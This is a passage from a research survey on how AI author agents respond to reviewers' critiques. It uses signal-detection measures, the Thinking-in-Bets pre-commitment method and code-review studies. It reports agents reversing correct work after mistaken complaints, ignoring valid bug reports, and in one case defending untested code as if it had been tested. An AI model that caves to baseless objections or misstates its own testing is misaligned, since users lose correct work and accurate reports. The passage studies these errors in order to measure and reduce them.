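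Their remedy is to measure several points on each curve. People in memory experiments rate their confidence from 1 to 6. This scale can be split in five places, and each split gives one point. An author agent could similarly rate how likely a critique is to be valid before deciding whether to change the work. The experimenter could also run the author with several prompts, from very compliant to very stubborn, and record WA and WR for each.

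The second method assumes that the prompts move the threshold without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a similar assumption with models that judged whether texts were AI-written. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons the criterion did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever it was told. The assumption therefore holds approximately, but an experimenter should check it for each author.

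A criterion may also reflect a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "No" meant acting, and found that the apparent caution of three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B was mostly a preference for answering "No". If an author must answer "yes" to accept a critique, the experimenter should also try a wording in which "yes" rejects it.

### Writing a record before reading the complaint

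In the study of Thinking-in-Bets, Bui compares prompts that make an agent more stubborn with a method intended to improve its judgement. The method needs no training. Before the agent reads the user's reply, it privately lists the main claims its work depends on. For each claim, it writes the probability that the claim is true and either cites supporting evidence, such as a passing test, or admits that it is guessing. It also lists approaches it has ruled out.

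The agent then reads the reply, works out which claims it concerns, and follows a revision rule:

| | Vague reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the claim at least 0.5 | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported failure and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Confidence below 0.5 | Ask one question before editing | Fix the disputed part and keep the rest |

After any checks, the agent updates its confidence in the affected claim. It keeps that part of the work if its new confidence is at least 0.5 and changes it otherwise. Suppose an agent has tested its averaging function on an empty list and recorded a confidence of 0.95 that this case works. If the user says only that the function "doesn't seem right", the agent keeps the code and asks for a failing case. If the user says that an empty list crashes it, the agent runs that case again.

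The early record is meant to stop the agent from discounting its own checks once it has read an objection. Under the main schedule, "Always-On", the agent writes a record before every reply. Under "On-Demand", it does so only if its overall confidence in the work is below 0.9. Under a third schedule, the agent checks its draft before submitting it, with no critic involved, so this schedule is not relevant to contests.

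Bui tested Gemini 4.0 Argon and four Gemini Flash models (3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash). All the critics were simulated users or prepared hints, not reviewer agents that could argue back. The agent gets credit for a successful correction only if it repairs the defect, so any d′ calculated from the scores partly reflects its skill at repair.

### Fewer false reversals on reports and patches

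The clearest success involved 20 scenarios, each with a finished report or calculation. In 15, the work was good and the user's complaint was mistaken, while in the other five the work was flawed and the user's correction was valid. Testing five models gave 75 trials with mistaken complaints and 25 with valid corrections.

| Method | False reversals | Valid fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
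| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before, without probabilities | 32 of 75 (42.7%) | 23 of 25 |
| Thinking-in-Bets | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

The share of work that passed after review rose from 58% to 89%. With the same rule, the share was only 65% when the agent wrote the record after reading the complaint. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 1.63 to 2.58 and the criterion rose from −0.93 to −0.11. This looks like both better judgement and a higher threshold, but with so few flawed reports, one more missed fix would lower d′ by about 0.3.

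In another test, the agents judged which requirements a finished code patch met, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Standard agents reversed 12.2% of their correct verdicts that a requirement was met, while agents using the method reversed 1 of 6,130, or 0.02%. However, all the complaints in this test were mistaken. Bui also tried a stricter rule that kept every claim with a confidence of at least 0.75, whatever the user said. This lowered balanced accuracy on all four models tested, from between 0.56 and 0.77 under the normal rule to about 0.50, little better than Ignore.

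### Comparison with stubbornness prompts

The fairest test of judgement used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. For each of the four Flash models, 238 hints challenged a right answer and 238 pointed out a real mistake. Bui compared the method with a rule to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, and with four prompts that told the models to be increasingly stubborn. The table gives balanced accuracy.

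| Model | Standard agent | Stand-firm rule | Strongest stubbornness prompt | Thinking-in-Bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 56.9% | 62.2% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| 3.5 Flash | 69.1% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| 3.6 Flash | 70.4% | 75.6% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

As the prompts grew more insistent, the agents resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones. With the strongest prompt, the gain outweighed the loss and balanced accuracy rose by 4.4 to 7.4 points, although Bui presents this as a fixed trade-off that Thinking-in-Bets avoids. Thinking-in-Bets beat that prompt by only 0 to 2.4 points, or at most about 11 of the 476 decisions. A simple instruction to be stubborn therefore produced most of the improvement that Thinking-in-Bets made over the standard agent.

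When the user complained without giving a hint, the method beat the strongest prompt by 2.1 and 3.6 points on the two 3.5 models but lost to it by 4.6 points on 3.6 Flash and 3.1 points on 3.8 Flash.

The same comparison weakens the result on reports. In a separate set of runs on the 20 scenarios, the strongest stubbornness prompt produced 1 false reversal in 75 and Thinking-in-Bets produced none. But 97 of 100 reports passed with the prompt and 94 with the method, which implies that agents fixed 23 of the 25 flawed reports with the prompt and 19 with the method. The standard 3.5 Flash agent gave in to 9 of 15 mistaken complaints in these runs, compared with all 15 in the main results, so the scores vary considerably between sets of runs.

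If agents told to be extremely stubborn still accept almost every valid correction, the corrections are too easy to show the harm stubbornness can do. The mistaken complaints may also have been easy to recognise. Bui notes that they were usually brief objections without a failing case, and under the revision rule a confident agent should resist vague replies. If vague complaints are mostly mistaken, an agent can do well by following this rule without judging their content.

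### Valid corrections lost on SycEval

Bui's main results for 1,000 questions from SycEval include only false reversals, which fell on every model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash they fell from 9.4% to 5.4%. An appendix table adds that this model's balanced accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.2%. The share of valid corrections that succeeded follows from these figures:

successful corrections = 2 × balanced accuracy − (1 − false reversals).

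For the standard agent this is 2 × 0.774 − 0.906 = 0.642, and with the method it is 2 × 0.702 − 0.946 = 0.458. The method reduced false reversals by 4 points, but it also reduced valid corrections by 18 points. The next table shows the same calculation for all five models, with the standard agent first in each pair.

| Model | False reversals | Balanced accuracy | Implied successful corrections | Implied d′ |
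|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17.3% → 8.3% | 78.2% → 77.4% | 73.7% → 63.1% | 1.58 → 1.72 |
| 3.5 Flash | 9.4% → 5.4% | 77.4% → 70.2% | 64.2% → 45.8% | 1.68 → 1.50 |
| 3.6 Flash | 10.8% → 5.8% | 79.1% → 73.1% | 69.0% → 52.0% | 1.73 → 1.62 |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.9% → 6.4% | 74.1% → 74.3% | 61.1% → 55.0% | 1.41 → 1.65 |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.5% → 3.6% | 67.5% → 65.8% | 43.5% → 35.2% | 1.21 → 1.42 |

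Successful corrections fell on every model. On 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, d′ also fell, so greater stubbornness is enough to explain the drop in false reversals. On the other three models, d′ rose slightly, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Those agents may have judged the rebuttals a little better while also raising a threshold that was already too high.

Another test gave a more favourable result, though corrections fell there too. It covered 767 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 367 of them right at first. The method cut false reversals from 37.1% to 12.3% and raised final accuracy from 48.9% to 54.9%. If the other 400 answers were all wrong at first, these totals imply that standard agents corrected 144 of them and agents with the method only 99. Standard agents thus changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected wrong ones (37% and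 36%). With the method, the rates were 12% and 25%, which suggests that agents became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the final accuracy of 4.0 Argon, which rarely gave up right answers even without the method, fell from 68.1% to 63.8%.

### Code review with hidden tests

The hidden-test code review comes closest to testing a contest protocol. An agent submitted a patch for one of 110 programming tasks, then received a complaint about one requirement. A hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid. The results below compare the standard agent with a version of the method that recorded claims and probabilities but no evidence.

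| Model | False reversals after mistaken complaints | Valid bug reports left without an edit | Tasks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% → 9.1% | 21 of 38 → 17 of 38 | 3.6% → 5.5% |
| 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 4.2% | 0 of 24 → 3 of 22 | 28.2% → 38.5% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9.1% → 4.2% | 0 of 12 → 2 of 12 | 40.7% → 38.6% |
| 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 0% | 4 of 24 → 10 of 25 | 13.5% → 24.5% |

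Only Flash-Lite improved on both kinds of error. Across the four models, the share of valid bug reports left without an edit rose from 26% to 33%, and to 44% when the record also included evidence. The final pass rates are hard to compare because each method started from its own patches. For example, with 3.5 Flash, 25.5% of the standard agent's patches passed before the complaint, compared with 31.2% of the method's. The best evidence for the method comes from 3.8 Flash with the full record. Its pass rate rose from 1.9% to 26.4%, while the standard agent's rose from 1.9% to 13.5%, even though 3.8 Flash with the full record left 10 of 26 valid reports without an edit.

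### Feedback while the agent is still coding

The results were less consistent when feedback arrived during the work. In one test, where all the complaints were mistaken by design, the share of tasks completed rose with the method from 55% to 70% for 3.8 Flash and from 30% to 35% for 4.0 Argon. Bui reports only these two pass rates in the main results table. According to the appendix, the other three models completed fewer tasks with the method, with Flash-Lite falling from 45% to 20%.

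A further test mixed mistaken complaints and valid bug reports in equal shares. Under the On-Demand schedule, 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 reported bugs instead of 12, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.735 to 0.837. On 3.6 Flash, successful corrections fell from 50% to zero and balanced accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.464. Across the four Flash models, the standard agent had the highest balanced accuracy of the seven methods tested (0.714, against 0.675 for On-Demand) and completed the most tasks.

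Even the gain on 3.8 Flash did not lead to more completed tasks overall. In the first run of 20 tasks, the model completed 14 with On-Demand and 11 without it, but across both runs it completed 21 of 40 with On-Demand and 23 without it.

The separate claims were useful in a small test where most of the feedback was valid. Under the stand-firm rule, 3.5 Flash made no edit after 6 of 11 valid bug reports, because it defended unfinished code as if it had tested it. With Thinking-in-Bets, it attempted a fix for all 11. But the standard agent also responded to every report it received, and it completed the same number of tasks.

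The method did most harm when early claims were guesses. In a test on financial questions, it lowered the Flash models' pass rates by 22 to 46 points. These models often began with a wrong calculation, and over 70% of replies gave useful hints. Complaints can also get into the record that is meant to help the agent resist them. In one coding session, the agent withstood a generic complaint, then cited it in its next record as evidence that the work needed revision. After another complaint, it rewrote the module, which then failed five of the six goals it had previously met.

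### What pattern of results shows better judgement

A protocol improves judgement if it lowers both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection on the same cases, since changing only the threshold for accepting critiques would lower one and raise the other. Flash-Lite came closest to this pattern in the hidden-test review, although an edit made after a valid report may not fix the problem.

If one error falls and the other rises, the experimenter should compare protocols at the same WA. Running the ordinary author with increasingly stubborn prompts gives its trade-off curve, and the new protocol must have a lower WR than that curve at the same WA. For the invented protocols, an author on the curve through Comply and Stand firm would have a WR of about 0.36 at a WA of 0.15. Contest has a WR of 0.20 at that WA, so stubbornness cannot explain its advantage.

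This comparison works only if the test includes valid critiques that a stubborn author would reject. The valid and invalid critiques should also be equally specific. One condition should be a placebo prompt as long as the new instructions. In the separate runs on reports, a placebo with no record lowered 3.5 Flash's false reversals from 9 of 15 to 6 of 15.

The curves of two protocols may cross, with one performing better at low WA and the other at high WA. In that case neither has better judgement in general, and the experimenter should report the range of WA over which each performs better.

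## Choosing a realistic share of valid critiques

A protocol with better judgement can still make more mistakes in use. Even Contest does worse than Ignore if nearly every critique is wrong. An experimenter choosing a protocol for a particular team therefore needs an estimate of π, the share of critiques that are valid (the "valid share").

The test should normally contain equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques, even if the shares differ in practice. If only 5% of 200 critiques are valid, the wrongful rejection rate (WR) depends on ten cases, and one decision changes it by ten percentage points. An even split gives each error rate 100 cases. It does not predict how often the author will go wrong in a team where a fifth of the critiques are valid, but the experimenter can calculate that by weighting the two error rates by the team's shares of valid and invalid critiques.

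### Break-even shares

The share of critiques that an author handles wrongly is

expected error = π × WR + (1 − π) × WA,

which is 1 minus plain accuracy. It treats the two kinds of error as equally costly. For each protocol it is a straight line that starts at WA, when no critiques are valid, and ends at WR, when all of them are:

- Comply: 0.60 − 0.55π
- Contest: 0.15 + 0.05π
- Stand firm: 0.05 + 0.55π
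- Ignore: π

Two protocols tie where their lines cross. For example, Ignore and Stand firm tie when π = 0.05 + 0.55π, so π = 0.11. Ignore is best below 0.11, Stand firm from 0.11 to 0.20, Contest from 0.20 to 0.75, and Comply above 0.75. Above 0.89, an author that accepted every critique unread would do better still. The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 critiques.

| Valid share | Comply | Contest | Stand firm | Ignore |
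|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.3 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| 15% | 51.8 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 19.5 | 54.5 | 90.0 |

You can quickly find a break-even share without drawing the lines. Contest's WA is 0.45 lower than Comply's, and its WR is 0.15 higher. Dividing 0.45 by 0.15 gives 3, so the two tie when there are three valid critiques for every invalid one.

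Contest's line is almost flat, so it is a safe choice when nobody knows the share of valid critiques. At worst, it makes 15 more mistakes per 100 critiques than the best of the four protocols, compared with 55 more for Stand firm, 60 for Comply and 95 for Ignore.

### How the author and reviewer determine the share

The valid share depends on three things: how often the author's work is flawed (f), how often the reviewer objects to flawed work (r), and how often it objects to correct work (a). If every objection to flawed work is valid and every objection to correct work is invalid, Bayes' rule gives

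π = f × r / [f × r + (1 − f) × a].

In Tanveer's experiment, the author was wrong on 48% of the problems, and the self-reviewer objected to 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. The formula gives a share of valid critiques of 69%.

Suppose a stronger author is wrong only 10% of the time and the reviewer is unchanged. In 1,000 answers, the reviewer objects to 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 315 of the 900 right ones. Only 85 of its 400 objections, or 21%, are valid. This share is lower than before because the reviewer has fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to misjudge.

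The next table extends the calculation to other authors and to gpt-oss-20b, the reviewer from another model family. gpt-oss-20b objected to 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones.

| Author's error rate | Valid share, self-review | Best of the four | Valid share, gpt-oss-20b | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | Comply | 98% | Comply |
| 48% | 69% | Contest | 96% | Comply |
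| 10% | 21% | Contest, narrowly | 76% | Comply, narrowly |
| 5% | 11% | Stand firm, narrowly | 60% | Contest |
| 2% | 5% | Ignore | 36% | Contest |

A protocol chosen with weak authors may therefore be wrong for strong ones. A team with a reviewer like the self-reviewer and an author that errs 70% of the time would sensibly choose Comply. If it later switched to an author that errs 10% of the time and kept Comply, the new author would mishandle 48% of the critiques, compared with 16% under Contest. Changing the reviewer matters just as much. Contest is the best protocol for authors that err between 9% and 55% of the time with the self-reviewer, but only between about 1% and 10% of the time with gpt-oss-20b.

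The figures for gpt-oss-20b are uncertain because its 2% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 52 right answers. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. At that rate, the valid share for an author that errs 10% of the time would fall from 76% to 38%.

Newer models give similar results when they review code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, so 94% of its rejections were of wrong patches.

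The sample contained far more wrong patches than usual. By the researchers' count, only 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, by Bayes' rule, 65% of Opus's rejections would be valid. For Haiku 5.5 at medium effort, which rejected 20 wrong patches and 7 correct ones, the share would be 27% (counting its three unusable verdicts as rejections). Shen and colleagues apply the same reweighting to the patches the reviewer accepts. Review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 90.9%. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, it would raise the share from 50% to 66.6%.

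A reviewer's instructions also affect the valid share. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on correct and buggy programs and found that they often said correct code violated its requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this problem worse. A team that rewrites its reviewer's prompt should estimate the valid share again.

### What the calculation assumes

An objection to flawed work can be invalid because it gives the wrong reason. Shen and colleagues had language models compare each rejection with the known defects. Across nine combinations of model and effort, 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches named the defect that made the patch wrong, 23 named part of it and 36 named something else. Some of those 36 may describe other real defects. If half of the self-reviewer's objections to wrong answers in Tanveer's experiment gave the wrong reason, the valid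 share would drop from 69% to 35%.

Some objections to correct work also have a basis. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches in the Django experiment, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and only one described a defect that does not occur. Those 18 critiques are invalid if a patch only has to match the official fix, but some may be valid if it has to meet the full specification. The experimenter should therefore estimate the valid share by the same standard used to label the test cases.

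The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at finding flaws in weak and strong authors' work. This is doubtful because strong authors probably make subtler mistakes. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 caught five of the six patches that got a clearly required behaviour wrong, but only 15 of the 32 that failed on something the task description did not require. If a stronger author leaves mostly flaws of the second type, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of its flaws, and the share of valid critiques will fall further than the table suggests.

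### Evidence from real code reviews

Most large samples of developers' responses to AI reviewers record whether developers accepted a critique rather than whether it was valid. The results also depend heavily on what counts as acceptance.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* studied developers' replies to 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit made between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4%, and discussed 7.3% with colleagues. Of the rejected comments, 43% were false positives, where the alleged problem did not exist. For another 42%, the developer had made a deliberate trade-off or preferred another style. A further 10% concerned requests outside the scope of the change, and the remaining 5% were redundant suggestions.

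These counts support several estimates of the valid share, depending on how the experimenter treats the disputed classes:

- If every rejected comment is invalid, 39% of the accepted and rejected comments are valid.
- If design choices, preferences and out-of-scope requests are left out, 57% are valid.
- If design choices and preferences count as valid and only out-of-scope requests are left out, 69% are valid.

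The middle estimate comes closest to testing whether a real defect exists. All three estimates rely on the developer's judgment, and all fall in the range where Contest is the best of the four protocols.

However, CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in these projects, and the researchers studied only the 9% that received a reply. The overall share of valid comments therefore depends mostly on the unanswered ones. If 57% of the answered comments were valid but only 10% of the unanswered ones were, the overall share would be about 14%, and Stand firm would be the best choice.

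Replies probably overrepresent disputes, since a developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without answering. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. When an AI agent reviewed human-written code, a related change directly followed its opening comment in 24.5% of conversations. The rate was 19.1% after a human reply and 7.2% after a further exchange. Comments that people argue over are therefore a poor sample of all review comments.

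*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* reports much higher figures. The study covers 54,713 comments by three agents and counts a comment as resolved if somebody marked its thread as resolved. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of comments by Copilot, 67.2% by Cursor and 54.8% by Codex. The researchers note that a resolved comment may not have been useful and an unresolved one may have been. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. In a sample of 470 of these discussions, developers had accepted the suggestion in 114, defended an intentional design in 112 and called the suggestion incorrect in 67.

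| Study | What counts as acceptance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | Somebody marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the agent |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer replies and agrees to act | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The agent's proposed code enters the merged project | 16.6% |

The definition of acceptance does not explain the whole gap, because the agents and projects also differ. The strictest measure undercounts valid critiques, because a developer may fix the problem in another way or abandon the whole change. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers proposed.

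Even a perfect record of acceptances would not reveal the valid share. That also depends on the author's error rates. Rearranging the formula for the share of critiques that an author accepts, WA + J × π (where J is Youden's index), gives

π = (share accepted − WA) / J.

An acceptance rate of 72.9% would imply that 89% of the critiques were valid if developers judged critiques as well as the author does under Contest, but only 37% if they were as compliant as the author is under Comply. A team that knows its author's WA and WR can use this formula to monitor the valid share without labelling every critique, as long as the two rates have not changed since the test.

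### Checking the critiques directly

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, had 80 experienced engineers check whether models' code review comments were correct, rather than relying on developers' reactions. Six models produced 2,145 comments on 200 code changes. Two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team settled disagreements. The finished benchmark contains 1,114 of these comments, which suggests that about half were valid.

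Reviewers differ widely around that average. When the researchers compared new reviews with the verified comments, the share that matched ranged from 5.1% to 39.9%, depending on the model and how it obtained information about the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 39.9% when it worked as an agent that could explore the code, but only 8.7% when it saw just the change and its description. The agent also made far fewer comments, 0.09 per patch instead of 1.72. Taken at face value, these figures would make Contest the best protocol for the agent and Ignore the best for the same model without tools.

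The true shares are probably higher, because a comment that matches nothing in the benchmark may still be correct. For about two thirds of the verified issues, only one of the six models spotted the problem, and not always the same one, so other reviewers would probably find valid issues that the benchmark lacks. All six models are also several generations old. The gap between the two set-ups is better evidence than either percentage.

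Outside code, some reviewers are about equally severe on good and bad work. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, compared AI reviews of 48 machine-learning papers with the official reviews and the area chairs' decisions. A reviewer using a single prompt with Claude Opus marked 49% of its concerns about accepted papers and 52% of its concerns about rejected papers as decisive, meaning serious enough to justify rejection. For such a reviewer, r and a in the formula above are nearly equal, so an objection is almost no evidence about the quality of the work, and the valid share is close to the author's error rate.

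Jin treats accepted papers as having no decisive flaws. On rejected papers, 33% of the reviewer's decisive concerns matched one that the area chair also considered decisive. If the reviewer raised equal numbers of decisive concerns about accepted and rejected papers, about 17% of them would be valid by this standard. The standard is strict because a valid concern must justify rejecting the paper, not just be true. An audit of 200 concerns that matched nothing in the official reviews suggested that many were legitimate. A model also had to infer the severity of most concerns from the text of the reviews.

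An author facing this reviewer could accept that a concern is real and still dispute its importance. A test for such disputes should label whether a concern is real separately from whether it is important, because a single figure for the share of valid critiques would be misleading.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that WA and WR stay the same when the mix of critiques changes. This holds by design if the author sees each critique in a new conversation and knows nothing about the reviewer's record, because the author then cannot detect the mix. The test critiques within each class must also resemble those in actual use. Both conditions may fail once a team has worked together for a while.

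An author that remembers earlier critiques may learn how far to trust the reviewer. In the terms of signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises the expected error is

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′.

With Contest's d′ of 1.88, an author that adjusted perfectly to a valid share of 21% would have a WA of 5% and a WR of about 40%. At a valid share of 69%, its WA would be 30% and its WR 9%. Both pairs are far from Contest's test rates of 15% and 20%. Adjusting would lower the expected error from 16% to about 13% in the first case and from 18% to 15% in the second, so assuming fixed rates would make the protocol look worse than it is.

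The threshold shifts in *Represented but misread* show that models can adjust in this way, at least when told what to expect. However, experience may not have the same effect as an explicit statement. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the user was always mistaken, so the models should have stopped trusting the user, but more models gave in as the conversation went on.

The reviewer may also change its behavior and stop raising critiques that are easy to refute if it knows that the author can demand evidence. Suppose it used to raise 100 valid critiques and 100 invalid ones, and half of the invalid ones were obvious mistakes that the author never accepted. The author accepted 15 of the 50 subtle ones, for a WA of 15%. Once the reviewer drops the obvious mistakes, the valid share rises from 50% to 67%, but WA doubles to 30%. If WR stays at 20%, reweighting the old rates by the new valid share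 would predict an overall error of 18%, but the true figure is 23%.

Yet the author is no worse off in this example, because it still makes 35 mistakes, now out of 150 critiques instead of 200. Its error rate per critique rises only because the reviewer has stopped raising easy cases. Comparisons between reviewers should therefore also report mistakes per task.

Many of the mistakes in practice may be obvious. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* found that in 43.4% of CodeRabbit's false positives, the agent had misunderstood the code under review, which an author could check immediately. In another 10.3%, the agent had missed code in other files. If newer reviewers stop making the first type of mistake sooner than the second, the remaining invalid critiques will be harder to refute.

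Reviewers change over time. The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, or 12.5 points over the study. CodeRabbit stores developers' feedback for later reviews, but its makers also changed the underlying models, so the rise can't be attributed to feedback alone. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a quarter of the surveyed developers reported adding feedback from earlier review sessions to their AI reviewer's instructions or context. A contest protocol would steadily produce such feedback, so it could gradually change the share of valid critiques that the team assumed when choosing the protocol.

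An experimenter can test for both effects. To see whether the author adapts, the experimenter can place the same critiques in long sessions where 20%, 50% or 80% of all critiques are valid, and let the author remember how earlier disputes ended. If WA and WR differ between the sessions, the experimenter should use the rates from the session closest to real use. To see whether the reviewer adapts, the experimenter can have it review the same work twice, once knowing that the author may contest its critiques and once believing that the author must accept them. Independent checkers can then compare the number, validity and difficulty of the critiques in the two sets.

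### Which shares to report

An evaluation should report each protocol's expected error at several shares of valid critiques, such as 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%, along with the shares at which two protocols have equal expected error. Teams with careful reviewers and teams with careless ones can then use the same results. Publishing the wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection rates separately also lets readers calculate the expected error for any other share.

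Break-even shares need a margin of uncertainty because they depend on measured error rates. If Contest's WR were 0.25 instead of 0.20, it would be the best protocol for valid shares between 0.22 and 0.69, rather than between 0.20 and 0.75. The valid share of 0.69 from Tanveer's self-review would then be almost exactly where Contest and Comply break even.

To estimate its own share of valid critiques, a team can draw a random sample of critiques that its reviewer has made of its author's work and have people label each one valid or invalid without seeing the author's replies. The sample must include critiques that the author ignored. A rough estimate is often enough. If 30 of 100 sampled critiques are valid, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 40%, entirely within Contest's range. The team should repeat the exercise whenever it replaces the author or the reviewer.

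An experimenter who wants to name the best protocol should choose the share of valid critiques before seeing the results, since almost any protocol can win at some share. Shen and colleagues similarly advise researchers who study code reviewers to state in advance what share of patches they expect to be wrong and how much weight they give to each kind of error.

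## Counting the cost of errors and the cost of the contest

Break-even shares based on error counts treat both kinds of error as equally costly and the contest as free. In practice a missed crash can cost far more than an unnecessary check for an empty list, and arguing about either takes tokens and time. A team can combine these costs in one figure, the expected cost per critique:

expected cost = π × M × WR + (1 − π) × H × WA + R,

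where π is the valid share, M is the cost of a missed defect, H is the average cost of a needless or harmful change, and R is the running cost per critique.

H is an average because many mistaken changes do no damage. Suppose a defect that reaches users costs $40, whether the author left it in or created it by accepting an invalid critique. If one in five wrongful acceptances creates such a defect and the other four each waste $2.50 of work, H is 0.2 × $40 + 0.8 × $2.50 = $10. A missed defect then costs four times as much as the average wrongful acceptance.

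That ratio changes which protocol is best. Ignoring running costs, Contest and Comply tie when π × M × 0.15 = (1 − π) × H × 0.45, where 0.15 is the gap between their wrongful rejection rates (WR) and 0.45 is the gap between their wrongful acceptance rates (WA). They tie at a valid share of 0.75 if the two errors cost the same, and at 0.43 if a missed defect costs four times as much. At a valid share of one half, a team that weighted both errors equally would therefore choose Contest, but would switch to Comply if it gave missed defects four times the weight.

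| Cost of a missed defect relative to a mistaken change | Stand firm overtakes Ignore | Contest overtakes Stand firm | Comply overtakes Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Equal | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 times | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 10 times | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Accepting a valid critique often doesn't remove the defect, although the formula assumes it does. When gpt-oss-20b reviewed the solutions in Tanveer's experiment, only half of the wrong answers that the author changed became right. If an author's repairs work half the time, accepting a valid critique saves only half of M on average, so the author has less reason to comply, and Comply overtakes Contest at 0.60 instead of 0.43.

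### Severity weights

M also varies from one defect to the next, so the experimenter can weight each valid critique in proportion to the cost of its defect. The weighted WR is the total weight of the valid critiques the author refuses, divided by the total weight of all valid critiques. Suppose a test has ten valid critiques, one about a crash with a weight of 10 and nine about minor faults with a weight of 1 each. An author that refuses only the crash report has a WR of 10% and a weighted WR of 53%, while one that refuses five of the minor critiques has a WR of 50% and a weighted WR of 26%. The expected cost formula still works with the weighted rate, provided M is the average cost over all the valid critiques.

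Invalid critiques need weights too. A mistaken request to rewrite a module puts more at risk than a mistaken request to rename a variable.

Some benchmarks already supply labels that could serve as a starting point. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) labels each defect in its code-review tasks by category, impact and severity. Severity labels usually only rank defects, so somebody still has to decide how many minor defects are as bad as one critical defect.

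*DIAGPaper* bases half of its severity score on past decisions. It divides how often area chairs mention each type of weakness by how often ordinary reviewers do, using more than 15,000 conference papers. The other half comes from ratings of validity and evidence that the agents produce during their dispute. Those ratings are useful for ranking weaknesses, but using them to test contest protocols would be a mistake, because a critique's weight would then depend on how well each side had argued. The experimenter should set the weights before any agent sees the critique.

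### When people disagree about the costs

Members of a team may disagree about how much worse a missed defect is than a false alarm. Reporting plain accuracy does not avoid the question, because accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write the cost of a false alarm as c and the cost of a miss as 1 − c, and show that accuracy is the special case where c is one half. They recommend choosing a range of plausible values for c and averaging the expected cost over that range only.

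Their example is a drug for preventing breast cancer. Guidelines recommend it above a certain risk of cancer, but the threshold varies from 1.66% to 3% between guidelines. These thresholds imply that a missed case is between 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. One of the four prediction models the researchers compared had the worst score over all possible values of c but the best score within the disputed range.

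For contest protocols with fixed error rates, however, an average can hide the disagreement. Suppose half of the critiques are valid and the team's estimates of the cost ratio run from 1 to 10. Contest has the lower expected cost when the ratio is below 3, and Comply does when it is above 3. Averaging evenly over the ratio favors Comply, while averaging evenly over c favors Contest, even though the range of estimates is the same.

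A clearer report gives the expected cost at both ends of the range and the ratio at which the ranking changes. For Comply and Contest, that ratio is 3 × (1 − π)/π. It is 12 if a fifth of the critiques are valid, so everyone in the team should prefer Contest, and 0.75 if four fifths are valid, in which case everyone should prefer Comply. The team's disagreement affects the choice only when the valid share is between 0.23 and 0.75.

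An author that estimates the probability that each critique is valid can adapt to any cost ratio. If its estimates are well calibrated, it should accept a critique whenever the probability exceeds H/(H + M), which is 20% when a missed defect is four times as bad as a mistaken change. The method of Flores and colleagues works well for such authors because the threshold changes with c and the average rewards good estimates over the whole disputed range.

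### What a contest costs to run

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams of agents with single agents, lists six measures of resource use to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent attempts, and calls to tools or verifiers. It compares each measure separately because a protocol can use less of one resource but too much of another.

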